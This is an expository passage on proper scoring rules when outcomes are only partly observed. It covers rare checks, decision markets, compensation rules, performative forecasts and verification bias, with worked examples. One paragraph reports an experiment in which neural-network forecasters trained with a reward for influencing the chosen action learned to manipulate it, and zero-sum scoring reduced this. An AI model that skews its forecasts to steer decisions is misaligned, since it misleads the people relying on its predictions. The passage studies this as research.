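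The variance is smallest, at Var(T)/π, when the default is G(r), the score that a truthful inspector expects. The buyer can calculate G(r) from the inspector's report. For a belief of 0.3 and a check rate of 38%, the standard deviation is 1.05 with a default of zero, 0.30 with a default of G(0.3) = 0.79, and about 0.30 with a constant default of 0.75. It would be 0.18 if the buyer opened everything.

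A higher default can require the inspector to pay the buyer. Suppose π(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r and she reports 0.05. With a default of zero, she gets 4.34 if the shipment is opened and sound, and 0.42 if it is opened and faulty. With a default of G(0.05), she gets 0.95 if the shipment stays sealed and 1.15 if it is opened and sound, but must pay the buyer 2.76 if it is opened and faulty. The payments for sound and faulty opened shipments differ by 3.91 under either default, because the difference is always G′(r)/π(r). To narrow the gap, the buyer has to check more often or scale down the whole score, and scaling down the score weakens the incentive to be truthful.

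An inspector who dislikes risk may misreport to avoid such swings. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that this can happen even if every outcome is revealed. In its example, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and earns 100 times the Brier reward. A truthful report earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while a report of 50% earns 75 for certain. If she is sufficiently risk-averse, she prefers to report 50%. With a constant default of 0.75 times the scale, rare checks strengthen this temptation because they make the payments for a truthful report more variable, while a report of 50% still earns a certain amount.

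A buyer who knows how the inspector values money can use the formula to set utilities, then pay the sum that gives the inspector each utility. For agents with exponential utility, Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) are supporting lines of a positive concave curve, where s is the payment and θ measures risk aversion. The buyer needs a good estimate of θ to use this result.

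Alternatively, he can pay in chances to win a fixed prize. Liu and Saona credit Lambert (2011) with showing that lotteries over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from people with a wide range of attitudes to risk. The three-payment scheme converts easily. The inspector wins with probability (1 + r)/2 if the shipment stays sealed, for certain if it is opened and faulty, and never if it is opened and sound. Her overall chance of winning is

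rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = 1/2 + pr − r²/2,

which is highest at r = p. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should therefore tell the truth. But a chance of winning cannot fall below zero or exceed one, so the buyer cannot make up for very rare checks with very large payments.

Bounded payments also make it harder to reward research. Liu and Saona find that when payments must lie between 0 and 1, a rule with two sets of payments, one for reports above the prior belief and one for reports below it, can give the strongest incentive to gather information about a yes-or-no event. The analyst then has a strong reason to learn whether the event is more or less likely than the prior suggests, but no reason to report her exact belief rather than another number on the same side of the prior.

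### Capped weights and wrong check rates

A buyer who worries about large payments might cap the weight 1/π(r). Suppose he caps it at 2 in the running example, with a default of zero. The cap applies to reports below 0.5, where the inspector expects 2π(r) times the ordinary expected score. Her expected payment therefore rises with the check rate again, and the old distortion returns. Every inspector with a belief between 0.05 and 0.5 does best by reporting 0.5, and even one who is certain that the shipment is sound reports 0.48. A constant default of 0.75 makes the cap much less harmful, because the inspector then has little to gain from a check. For example, an inspector who believes 0.3 reports 0.33.

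Errors in the check rate have a similar effect. If the buyer calculates his payments from a rate π̂(r) but the true rate is π(r), the inspector expects

B(r) + (π(r)/π̂(r)) · (T̄(r; p) − B(r)),

where T̄(r; p) is her expected score under T. If all the check rates are wrong by the same factor and the default is constant, her best report is still the truth. The trouble starts when the error varies with the report. Suppose the buyer plans to open shipments at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6r, but his staff are too busy to open all the suspicious ones, so the true rate is 0.2 + 0.5r. An inspector who knows this and believes 0.3 will report 0.23 if the default is zero, but 0.297 if it is 0.75.

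With a default of G(r), she would report about 0.28. That default gives the lowest variance, but it changes with the report, so the overall level of the check rate also matters. In this example, a constant 0.75 is better because its variance is almost as low and mistakes about the check rate do less damage.

### Choosing checks before or after reading the reports

The buyer can avoid most of these calculations if, before reading any reports, he picks at random which shipments to open. The check rate is then constant, so ordinary scores with a constant default are enough, and he doesn't need to know the exact rate. For this reason, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* recommends making audits, or at least a small share of them, independent of the reports.

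However, random checks can require the buyer to open many more shipments than the three-payment scheme does. Suppose no two payments may differ by more than 2, and the buyer wants a misreport to lower the inspector's expected payment by (r − p)². If he checks at a constant rate, he has to open at least half of the shipments. Under the three-payment scheme, he opens each one with probability r, so if the average honest report is 5%, he opens only 5% of them. If he opened a random 5% and kept the same range of payments, a misreport would cost her only a tenth as much.

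The peer-grading scheme of Zarkoob and colleagues similarly reduces checking, cutting the share of assignments that the teaching assistant checks from 50% to 18%. The reward for a confirmed grade is fixed, so the scheme adjusts the check rates instead of using weights. A careless student who always guessed the common grade would be right 74% of the time, and one who always guessed the rarer grade would be right 26% of the time. Checking the rarer grade 2.8 times as often gives both guesses the same expected reward. The rates are also just high enough for honest work to earn as much as guessing, after accounting for the effort it takes.

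Part of the reduction in checking comes from paying different amounts for the two grades. If the teacher paid 2.8 times as much for a confirmed rare grade as for a confirmed common one, checking all assignments at the same 29% rate would be enough, with the same maximum reward. Checking the two grades at different rates lowers the share from 29% to 18%. This second reduction shrinks as more students grade each assignment, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them reports the rarer grade. The assistant's share rises to 23% with ten graders and approaches 29% with very many.

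Varying the check rate with the reported grade can also work where a fixed rate with a single reward cannot. For example, if the reward is ten times the cost of grading, guessing the common grade is more profitable than honest work even when everyone is checked. Checking about 25% of reports of the common grade and 72% of reports of the rarer one makes honest work a best strategy.

The best scheme sometimes requires the teacher to leave a student unchecked even though he already knows whether the assistant agrees with that student. Once the assistant has graded an assignment, comparing that grade with every student's takes no extra work. But Zarkoob and colleagues prove that always doing so would increase the total number of checks needed, if the reward stays fixed and one grade is more common than the other.

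The same principle lets a buyer who uses a random list protect his factory by opening suspicious shipments that are not on it, as long as he ignores what he finds in them when he pays the inspector. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a peer-grading system in which an instructor could do something similar. By default, the system picks assignments for spot checks uniformly at random, but assistants may add their own checks, for instance when reviewers disagree or one seems unreliable. Nobody knows the probability of these extra checks, so the instructor cannot weight them correctly. He can still use them to correct students' marks, while basing the reviewers' rewards on the random checks alone.

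## When the forecast decides which outcome can be observed

A buyer who doubts a report can always open one more shipment, because its contents exist whether or not he looks. But when he uses forecasts to choose between actions, he can't check the outcome of an action he didn't take. Suppose he has one order to place with either supplier A or supplier B. He asks the inspector how likely each is to deliver on time, gives the order to the one she rates higher, and pays her the Brier reward for that supplier's forecast. Nobody can then find out whether the other supplier would have delivered on time.

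The inspector believes A has a 0.1 chance of delivering on time and B a 0.6 chance. If she reports both truthfully, B gets the order and her expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If she instead reports 0.05 for B, A gets the order, and because her forecast for A is still truthful, her expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The buyer ends up with a supplier that will probably be late, and he can't detect the lie from his records because it was about B and he observes only A's delivery.

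### What no score can do

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. They showed that no score can make truthful reports about every action strictly best, and that the same is true for any rule that picks an action without randomizing. Suppose two inspectors agree that B's chance is 0.6, but one puts A's chance at 0.1 and the other at 0.3. Both expect the same payment from any pair of reports that sends the order to B, because only B's delivery can affect what they get. If one inspector's truthful pair pays more, the other will want to send it too. If both pairs pay the same, neither inspector does strictly better by sending her own.

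The buyer might settle for picking the right supplier and getting an honest forecast for that one, even if he doesn't learn the truth about the rejected supplier. Othman and Sandholm proved that even this is impossible with a score that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, as the Brier and log scores do. Under such a score, G(0.1) = G(0.9), and G is lowest at one half. The inspector therefore prefers the supplier whose chance of being on time is further from one half, while the buyer wants the one more likely to be on time.

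For a single expert, an asymmetric score solves the problem. The inspector can steer the order to either supplier by understating the other's chance of success, so she will choose the one with the higher G. Truth is best for all beliefs only if G never falls as the chance of success rises. For the Brier reward, the slope of G is 2p − 1, which is negative below one half. A bonus of 1 for on-time delivery raises the slope to 2p. The inspector then expects 1.36 from the truth and 1.01 from the lie. Apart from a constant, this is the score Othman and Sandholm constructed. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) derives it from a general formula covering every decision rule. The bonus would not affect the inspector's best report if the buyer saw every outcome, but here it changes which outcome she wants him to see.

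The bonus doesn't help when several experts forecast in turn. In the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders revise a shared set of forecasts, one for each action. Each trader earns the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, and forecasts for actions not taken are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast chance of a profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

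If she corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance of being profitable, the company chooses solar, and under the Brier score she expects to earn (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9 for her correction. A bonus for a profitable project wouldn't change her incentives, because she is paid the difference between the new score and the old one, and the bonus would appear in both. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule gives traders a reason to be honest in a market where the decision maker always chooses the option with the best forecast.

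### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues found a way to make such markets truthful in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision-maker gives every action a positive probability of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. This is the same weighting that corrects for rare checks. Suppose the buyer picks the supplier with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The table compares the inspector's expected payments.

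| Choice of supplier | Payment | Truth | B reported as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast | Brier reward | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Always the higher forecast | Brier reward, plus 1 if on time | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| Higher forecast with probability 0.9 | Brier reward | 0.775 | 0.865 |
| Higher forecast with probability 0.9 | Brier reward divided by the probability | 1.67 | 1.37 |

In the last row, the probabilities cancel, and the truthful inspector expects 0.76 + 0.91, as if both suppliers had received an order and she had been paid for both forecasts. If she lies about B, she still expects 0.91 for A but only 0.46 for B, whichever supplier is the favourite. The third row shows that randomizing without weighting is not enough. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary scores can fail even if every action always has some chance of being chosen. They also prove that weighted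 scores remain strictly proper when the forecasts affect these probabilities, provided that the decision-maker knows them. If he has to estimate them, it is unclear whether any estimate would be accurate enough on average to preserve the guarantee.

Under Chen and his co-authors' method, choosing A one time in ten lowers the buyer's chance of an on-time delivery from 0.6 to 0.55. He can raise it to 0.595 by choosing A only one time in a hundred, but if he then chooses A and it is late, he owes the inspector 0.99/0.01 = 99 instead of 9.9. Chen and colleagues prove that if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero, a strictly proper decision market has no upper limit on its possible loss.

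A budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. If the buyer can pay at most 10, he must choose A with probability at least 0.099, because the largest unweighted payment for a forecast of 0.1 is 0.99. He can give the remaining probability to B. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes an insurance scheme that shifts the risk of large payments from the market's creator to a third party.

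In a market, no strictly proper scheme can avoid this randomization. If an action has no chance of being taken, a trader's belief about it cannot affect her expected payment, so she has no strict reason to reveal it. With a single expert, there is slightly more freedom. Chen and Kash give a rule that chooses each action with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. In the supplier example, A gets the order with probability 1/7 and B with probability 6/7. The inspector receives 1.03 if the delivery is on time and pays 0.37 if it is late, so she expects 0.37 from the truth and 0.07 from the lie.

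With two suppliers, no payment under this rule exceeds 2, even though a supplier's chance of being chosen can be close to zero. The inspector's forecast sets these chances, so the rule can make payments depend less on the forecast for a supplier as that supplier's chance falls. This doesn't work in a market, because later traders can change the chances after a forecast has been made. Even the single-expert rule gives every supplier some chance of being chosen, unless the forecast for that supplier is exactly zero.

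Forecasters also have to believe that the buyer will follow through. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who asks which of two developers would finish a project on time, and who must then be willing to hire the slower one. They concede that this is not credible, and think decision markets will probably need a more credible mechanism before they can be used in practice. Their guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time, so a trader who can trade twice may first mislead the others and then profit from correcting them.

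### Asking for a recommendation

The buyer can avoid randomizing if he asks the inspector only which supplier to use, always follows her advice, and pays her a share of the profit. Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that, apart from a technical condition, a score can make an expert recommend the decision-maker's favourite action exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent his preferences. Anyone who maximizes expected profit has such preferences. A buyer who would rather toss a coin between two suppliers than use either one does not, because a convex function is never higher at a mixture than at the better of the two.

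Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a payment that gets the expert to make a good recommendation can strictly elicit only one fact about the recommended action's results, its expected utility. Suppose supplier A is certain to bring the buyer a profit of 50, while supplier B will bring 100 with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise. B has the slightly higher expected profit, 51. But if the buyer pays a Brier reward for the forecast of the three possible profits, the inspector expects 1 for recommending A and only 0.75 for B, because A's result is easier to predict.

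The problem goes beyond the Brier score. If two actions would give the buyer the same expected profit, the expert must expect the same payment for recommending either. Otherwise, a small improvement to the action that pays her less would make it better for the buyer, but she would still recommend the other.

Now suppose a profit of 50 is certain, but she forecasts probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for profits of 0, 50 and 100. This forecast is an equal mixture of the truth and a coin toss between 0 and 100, both of which have a mean of 50. If the forecast were correct, it would earn the usual payment for a mean of 50. That payment is the average of what the forecast would earn under each part of the mixture. It cannot earn more than the usual payment under either part, because a truthful forecast would do at least as well, so it must earn exactly that payment under both. She therefore earns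 as much from the false forecast as from a truthful one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays 1 if the delivery is on time, and the price of the next small fraction of a share equals the number of shares the inspector already holds. If she recommends B, she buys 0.6 shares for 0.18 and expects to get back 0.36, a gain of 0.18. If she recommends A, she buys 0.1 shares and expects a gain of only 0.005. The number of shares she buys reveals her probability, and her stake in the project makes her want the better supplier. Apart from a constant, the bonus scheme for a single expert is the same arrangement with every payment doubled.

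With several experts, the scheme must not let anyone bet against the project, since an expert with such a bet would profit from bad advice. The trader in the solar example made such a bet when she lowered the solar forecast, because her position then paid off if solar lost money.

A buyer who knows that his options are not nearly tied can learn more. Boeken and colleagues pay the expert the utility the decision-maker obtains, plus a strictly proper score scaled to lie between 0 and Δ, where Δ is less than the smallge gap in expected utility between any two actions. If profits are measured in hundreds, A is worth 0.5 and B 0.51. With Δ = 0.1, the inspector expects 0.6 for recommending A and 0.585 for B, so she recommends the wrong supplier. With Δ = 0.005, she expects 0.505 for A and 0.514 for B, so she recommends B and truthfully forecasts its full range of results. This is consistent with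 Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which applies to payments that must work for every possible belief, including those in which two actions are almost equally good.

### Compensating an expert for the decision

In Boutilier's example of the mayor choosing between the park and the banquet hall, everyone sees whether it rains, but the forecaster has a personal interest in the choice. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and values a booking at 0.1 units of Brier score. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.3, reporting 0.5 worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04 but secures a booking worth 0.1 to her.

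Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*. The mayor pays a proper score minus whatever benefit the forecaster gets from his decision. Her benefit and the deduction cancel, leaving only the proper score. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. The mayor can make the deduction after he decides, so the forecaster doesn't have to know his threshold. But he may have to pay her enough to take part, or she might prefer to say nothing and hope he books the hall anyway.

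He also needs to know how much she values the booking. If his estimate is off by up to 0.01, she may gain by misreporting her belief, but only by 0.1 or less, because a larger misreport would lose her more than 0.01. Such misreports change his decision only if her belief is close to his threshold, where he is nearly indifferent about which venue he uses.

The inspector in the supplier example has an interest in the decision too. She expects 0.91 if A gets the order and 0.76 if B does. The buyer can't deduct these amounts, because they depend on her beliefs. Calculating them from her report doesn't work either, because if he pays S(r, y) − G(r), she does best by reporting a probability halfway between her belief and one half. A belief of 0.1 becomes a report of 0.3.

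Boeken and colleagues estimate the deduction from repeated outcomes instead. Suppose the buyer places n separate orders with the chosen supplier after receiving a forecast r, and a fraction p̂ of them arrive on time. He charges the inspector

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average, the second term cancels the part of the first that is due to chance, so her expected charge is (r − p)². This is the *divergence* between forecast and truth, which equals the expected Brier loss minus the part that depends on how predictable the outcome is. For example, if she reports 0.6 for B and the buyer places two orders, she pays 0.16 if both are on time, pays 0.36 if both are late, and receives 0.24 if only one is on time. If she believes the probability is 0.6, she expects these amounts to average to zero.

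She now expects zero from a truthful forecast for either supplier, so she neither gains nor loses by steering the order towards A. Giving her a small share of the profit would break the tie in favour of B. Alternatively, the buyer could give both suppliers some chance of getting the order, so that she would expect to lose by lying about either one. The method requires at least two independent outcomes from the chosen action, so it could help a buyer who places many orders but not a firm hiring one chief executive.

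### Experts in competition

Selling shares requires the decision-maker to put a value on every possible outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that this is often too difficult. Hudson's method keeps the score symmetric but uses two or more experts. Each expert receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so the amounts they receive always add up to zero. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best.

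Suppose two inspectors both know that A's chance is 0.1 and B's is 0.6. If both are truthful, each gets zero. If one reports 0.05 for B, the buyer believes the other and still chooses B, and the inspector who lied expects to lose 0.55² ≈ 0.30. If both report 0.05 for B, A gets the order and both expect zero, but either could expect to gain 0.30 by reporting 0.6 for B instead. An inspector who exaggerated A's chance so that A got the order would lose to a truthful rival in the same way. Moving the order to a more predictable supplier raises both scores equally, so neither inspector gains from it.

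Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes his favourite action and every expert forecasts it truthfully. She also proves that no symmetric score outside this zero-sum family can guarantee that result. Experts have only a weak incentive to forecast truthfully for rejected actions, but the decision-maker can make the incentive strict for some of those actions by randomizing among the ones he finds acceptable. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, he never has to risk a disastrous action.

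These proofs assume that all the experts have the same information. Without this assumption, an inspector who knows more about one supplier has a reason to get it chosen, like a trader in a decision market. Suppose both inspectors put B's chance at 0.7. The first has learned that A's chance is 0.65, while the second still thinks it is 0.3. If both are truthful, B gets the order and each expects to gain nothing. But if the first inspector reports 0.71 for A, A gets the order even though B is the better supplier. Her forecast for A is off by 0.06 and her rival's by 0.35, so she expects to gain 0.35² − 0.06² ≈ 0.12.

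Hudson also tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice of action. With ordinary scores, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

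In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had learned to manipulate the choice. Making each network compete against a slightly different version of itself reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. The two versions sometimes disagreed, which is mild evidence that the method can work despite some differences between forecasters. But both came from the same network, so the test provides little evidence about experts with separate private information.

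### Changing the outcome itself

In the supplier examples, the forecasts determine who gets the order but not how well that supplier then performs. Other forecasts, called *performative*, influence the event they predict. Suppose the inspector publishes a probability r that a supplier will still be in business next year. Lenders read it, so the supplier's chance of survival becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. The only correct forecast is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under the Brier reward, this forecast gives her an expected reward of 0.75. She can expect a higher reward, 0.8, by reporting either 1, which raises the supplier's chance of survival to 0.8, or 0, which lowers it to 0.2.

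Everyone will see whether the supplier survives, so report-independence, outcome-independence and positivity all hold. But McCarthy's condition that the forecaster cannot influence the event fails. Dividing the score by the revelation probability would change nothing, because that probability is 1. Hudson warns that proper scores can reward forecasters for making the world more predictable, whether or not this is good for anyone.

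Forecasting the outcome of each action separately removes this influence if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. For this condition to hold, the list of actions must be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts of how much she would enjoy lunch at several restaurants. If the forecast for one is low, she might still go there but order something cheap and enjoy her meal less. The forecast then affects her enjoyment without changing her choice of restaurant. Listing each dish as a separate action would prevent this. It would also make the list longer, but Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed to search a list grows only with the logarithm of its length.

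The divergence score of Boeken and colleagues can work even when the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose the inspector publishes the same probability r for several similar suppliers. Each supplier's survival depends on r as described, but not on whether the others survive. Her expected charge is the squared gap between r and 0.2 + 0.6r, which is 0.04 if she reports 0 or 1 and zero only if she reports 0.5.

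However, the score can't elicit a correct forecast when none exists. In the Covid-19 example, any single probability of an outbreak proves wrong.

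## Biased accuracy figures, even from honest forecasters

An inspector who always reports what she believes can still look more or less accurate than she is, because the buyer can calculate her accuracy only from the shipments he opens. Suppose she reports a 0.9 probability of a fault for 500 shipments and 0.5 for another 500, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second are faulty. Her Brier loss on a shipment is (r − y)², where r is her report and y is 1 if the shipment is faulty and 0 if not. It averages 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so her true average is 0.17. If the buyer opens 450 shipments from the first group and 50 from the second, with the same average losses, he calculates an average of 0.106. Opening more shipments in the same proportions would make this figure more precise but no closer to 0.17.

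He can at least see that her forecasts are calibrated, because 90% of the shipments he opened in the 0.9 group were faulty, as were half of those he opened in the 0.5 group.

This comparison fails if the outcome affects which shipments he opens. Suppose he opens 90% of faulty shipments and 30% of sound ones, as in the example of complaints from the factory floor. He then finds faults in 75% of the shipments he opens from the 0.5 group and 96% of those from the 0.9 group, so her forecasts look too low. Her average loss on the opened shipments is 0.127, which is still lower than her true average over all shipments. If he raised her forecasts to match what he found, he would make them worse.

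### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually perform a biopsy only on patients whose screening test was positive, because biopsies are invasive. A screening test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Researchers who count only patients with biopsies leave out most people who tested negative. Sensitivity then tends to look too high, because the count omits sick people the test missed, and specificity too low, because the count omits healthy people the test cleared.

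The mistake was once common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognized. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that researchers still use:

1. Sort the patients by their test results.
2. In each group, find the share of verified patients who have the disease.
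3. Apply that share to the unverified patients in the same group.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test results, doctors are no more likely to verify the sick than the healthy. The correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% in a study of breast cytology, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*.

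*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive, and 166 men had one. Among those men, the specificity of MRI was 50.7%. The correction raised it to 78.9%, while the estimated sensitivity stayed at about 88%.

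That sensitivity depends heavily on one man's biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only he had one, because software had flagged a lesion on his scan. The biopsy found no significant cancer, so the method assigned none to the other 220. If it had found significant cancer, the method would have assigned it to all of them, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%. Day and colleagues recommend biopsying a random sample of people who test negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* bases the conclusion in its title on simulations of studies with few false negatives.

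### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Bail is a standard example. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases him, so an algorithm that predicts such crimes has no outcomes for the defendants whom judges detained. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the algorithm is supposed to improve.

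Missing outcomes can change which model looks best. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) compared three models that predict loan defaults, using 390,644 applications from 2012, of which only 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. It scored the models by their average Brier loss among the worst 5% of cases. On the issued loans, a model trained to give defaults extra weight did best. Mansouri then estimated the losses for all applicants, assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded details. By this estimate, the same model was the worst of the three, at 0.813 compared with 0.733 for the best. But nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of them received a loan, so the estimate for them is an extrapolation.

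### Three estimators

*Weighting* divides each observed loss by the chance of observing it, as in the payments that correct for rare checks. The opened shipments have total losses of 40.5 in the 0.9 group and 12.5 in the 0.5 group. The buyer divides these totals by the groups' check rates, 0.9 and 0.1, and gets an average loss of (40.5/0.9 + 12.5/0.1)/1,000 = 0.17. As before, he has to know the check rates, none of them can be zero, and the opened shipments in each group must be a fair sample.

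*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that check rates of zero are common under selective labels, because experts never let through the cases they find easiest to reject. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. The paper proposes treating the experts' implied prediction as the true outcome in cases they almost always reject. These filled-in outcomes are accurate only if the experts are right, and an evaluation on the completed data can't show whether they are.

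*Filling in* uses a model to predict the losses the buyer did not observe. He fits the model to the opened shipments, applies it to every shipment, and averages the predictions. In this example, the model can be the average loss in each group, which again gives 0.17. The correction by Begg and Greenes works this way. The buyer doesn't need to know the check rates, but the model has to be accurate for the sealed shipments, including kinds he rarely opens.

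The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. Let m be the predicted loss for a shipment, L its actual loss, π the check rate, and z = 1 if the buyer opens it. He averages

m + (z/π) · (L − m)

over all shipments. He starts from the prediction and uses the opened shipments to correct its errors, weighting each correction by 1/π. If the predictions are right on average, the corrections average zero, even with the wrong weights. If the weights are right, the corrections remove any error in the predictions. The table shows what happens if he wrongly believes that he opened half of each group, or wrongly predicts a loss of 0.106 for every shipment.

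| Predicted losses | Correct check rates | Check rates wrongly set to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.09 and 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Wrong: 0.106 for all | 0.170 | 0.106 |

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends this estimator to evaluating a model developed at one hospital for use at another. The two hospitals may have different kinds of patients, and the first has outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the right answers. In the three hospitals whose patients differed most from those at the original hospital, it was less biased than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. In further simulations, where an unrecorded factor influenced both the outcome and whether anyone observed it, every estimator they tested became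 more biased as this influence grew.

### When the reason for a check is not on file

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a severe case of this problem in heart medicine. Doctors can confirm some kinds of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, only by threading a tube into the heart's arteries. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone this procedure. The models read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed.

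Schubert and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on patients who had undergone the procedure. For the 65,854 emergency visits with neither the procedure nor a stress test, they checked whether the models predicted death or other serious heart problems within 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so the patients the models rated as safer tended to do worse.

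The likely explanation is that doctors also use information that is not in the ECG, such as symptoms and blood tests. They seldom order the procedure for a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them. Among the patients they select, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with a higher risk of disease, and the models learn this pattern even though a normal ECG suggests a lower risk in everyone else.

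Serious heart problems within 30 days are an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis, so the change of outcome could explain part of the fall. But models trained to detect kinds of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same outcome. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310.

Schubert and colleagues then tested weighting in a simulation. Without weights, the AUC among untested patients was 0.378. Weighting the training data by each patient's chance of being tested, estimated from the model's input alone, left it at 0.378. When the weights also reflected the extra information doctors had used, the AUC rose to 0.638.

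Good results on patients with known outcomes also revealed little about performance on the others in a cardiac arrest study by Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of the 2,497 patients, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Two models had almost the same AUC on the remaining patients (0.882 and 0.884), but for the patients with unknown outcomes, one model's predictions differed from experts' estimates by 0.41 on average, and the other's by 0.05. The experts may be wrong, but the two models clearly disagree about these patients, and the AUCs don't reflect that disagreement.

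### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people decide which outcomes are revealed, and cases are randomly assigned to them, differences in their leniency can help correct for unrecorded facts. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced one such method, called *contraction*. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter judge releases 70%. Researchers start with the defendants the lenient judge released and remove those the algorithm rates riskiest, until 70% of that judge's original caseload remains. They know what all the remaining defendants did after release, so they can compare this group's crime rate with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The method cannot test the algorithm at release rates above 90%, and it treats the lenient judge's own detentions as if the algorithm had made them.

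*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses the same differences to estimate how common an outcome is in the whole population. Suppose two foremen decide which crates to open, and each crate goes to one of them at random. Half of the crates are dented, but nobody records which ones. Faulty parts are found in 80% of dented crates and 20% of undented ones, so the overall fault rate is 50%.

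| | Keen foreman | Reluctant foreman |
|---|---|---|
| Dented crates opened | 100% | 60% |
| Undented crates opened | 60% | 20% |
| All crates opened | 80% | 40% |
| Opened and faulty, as a share of all crates | 46% | 26% |

The fault rate among opened crates is 57.5% for the keen foreman and 65% for the reluctant one, and both figures are too high. Compared with the reluctant foreman, the keen one opens an extra 40% of all crates and finds faults in an extra 20% of all crates. Dividing 20 by 40 gives the correct fault rate of 50%.

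This works because the keen foreman opens 40 percentage points more of both kinds of crate, so the extra crates are a fair sample of all crates. Suppose the reluctant foreman instead opened 80% of dented crates and no undented ones. He would still open 40% of all crates, but he would find faults in 32% of all crates, and the estimate would be 14/40, or 35%. Chen, Li and Mao prove that their formula is correct exactly when a condition of this kind holds, and they consider it too strong for many applications.

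Without it, the buyer can still find a range. The keen foreman finds faults in 46% of all crates and leaves 20% sealed, so the overall fault rate must be between 46% and 66%. With two judges or foremen, each one's records give a range, and the true rate must lie in both because assignment is random.

### Bounds

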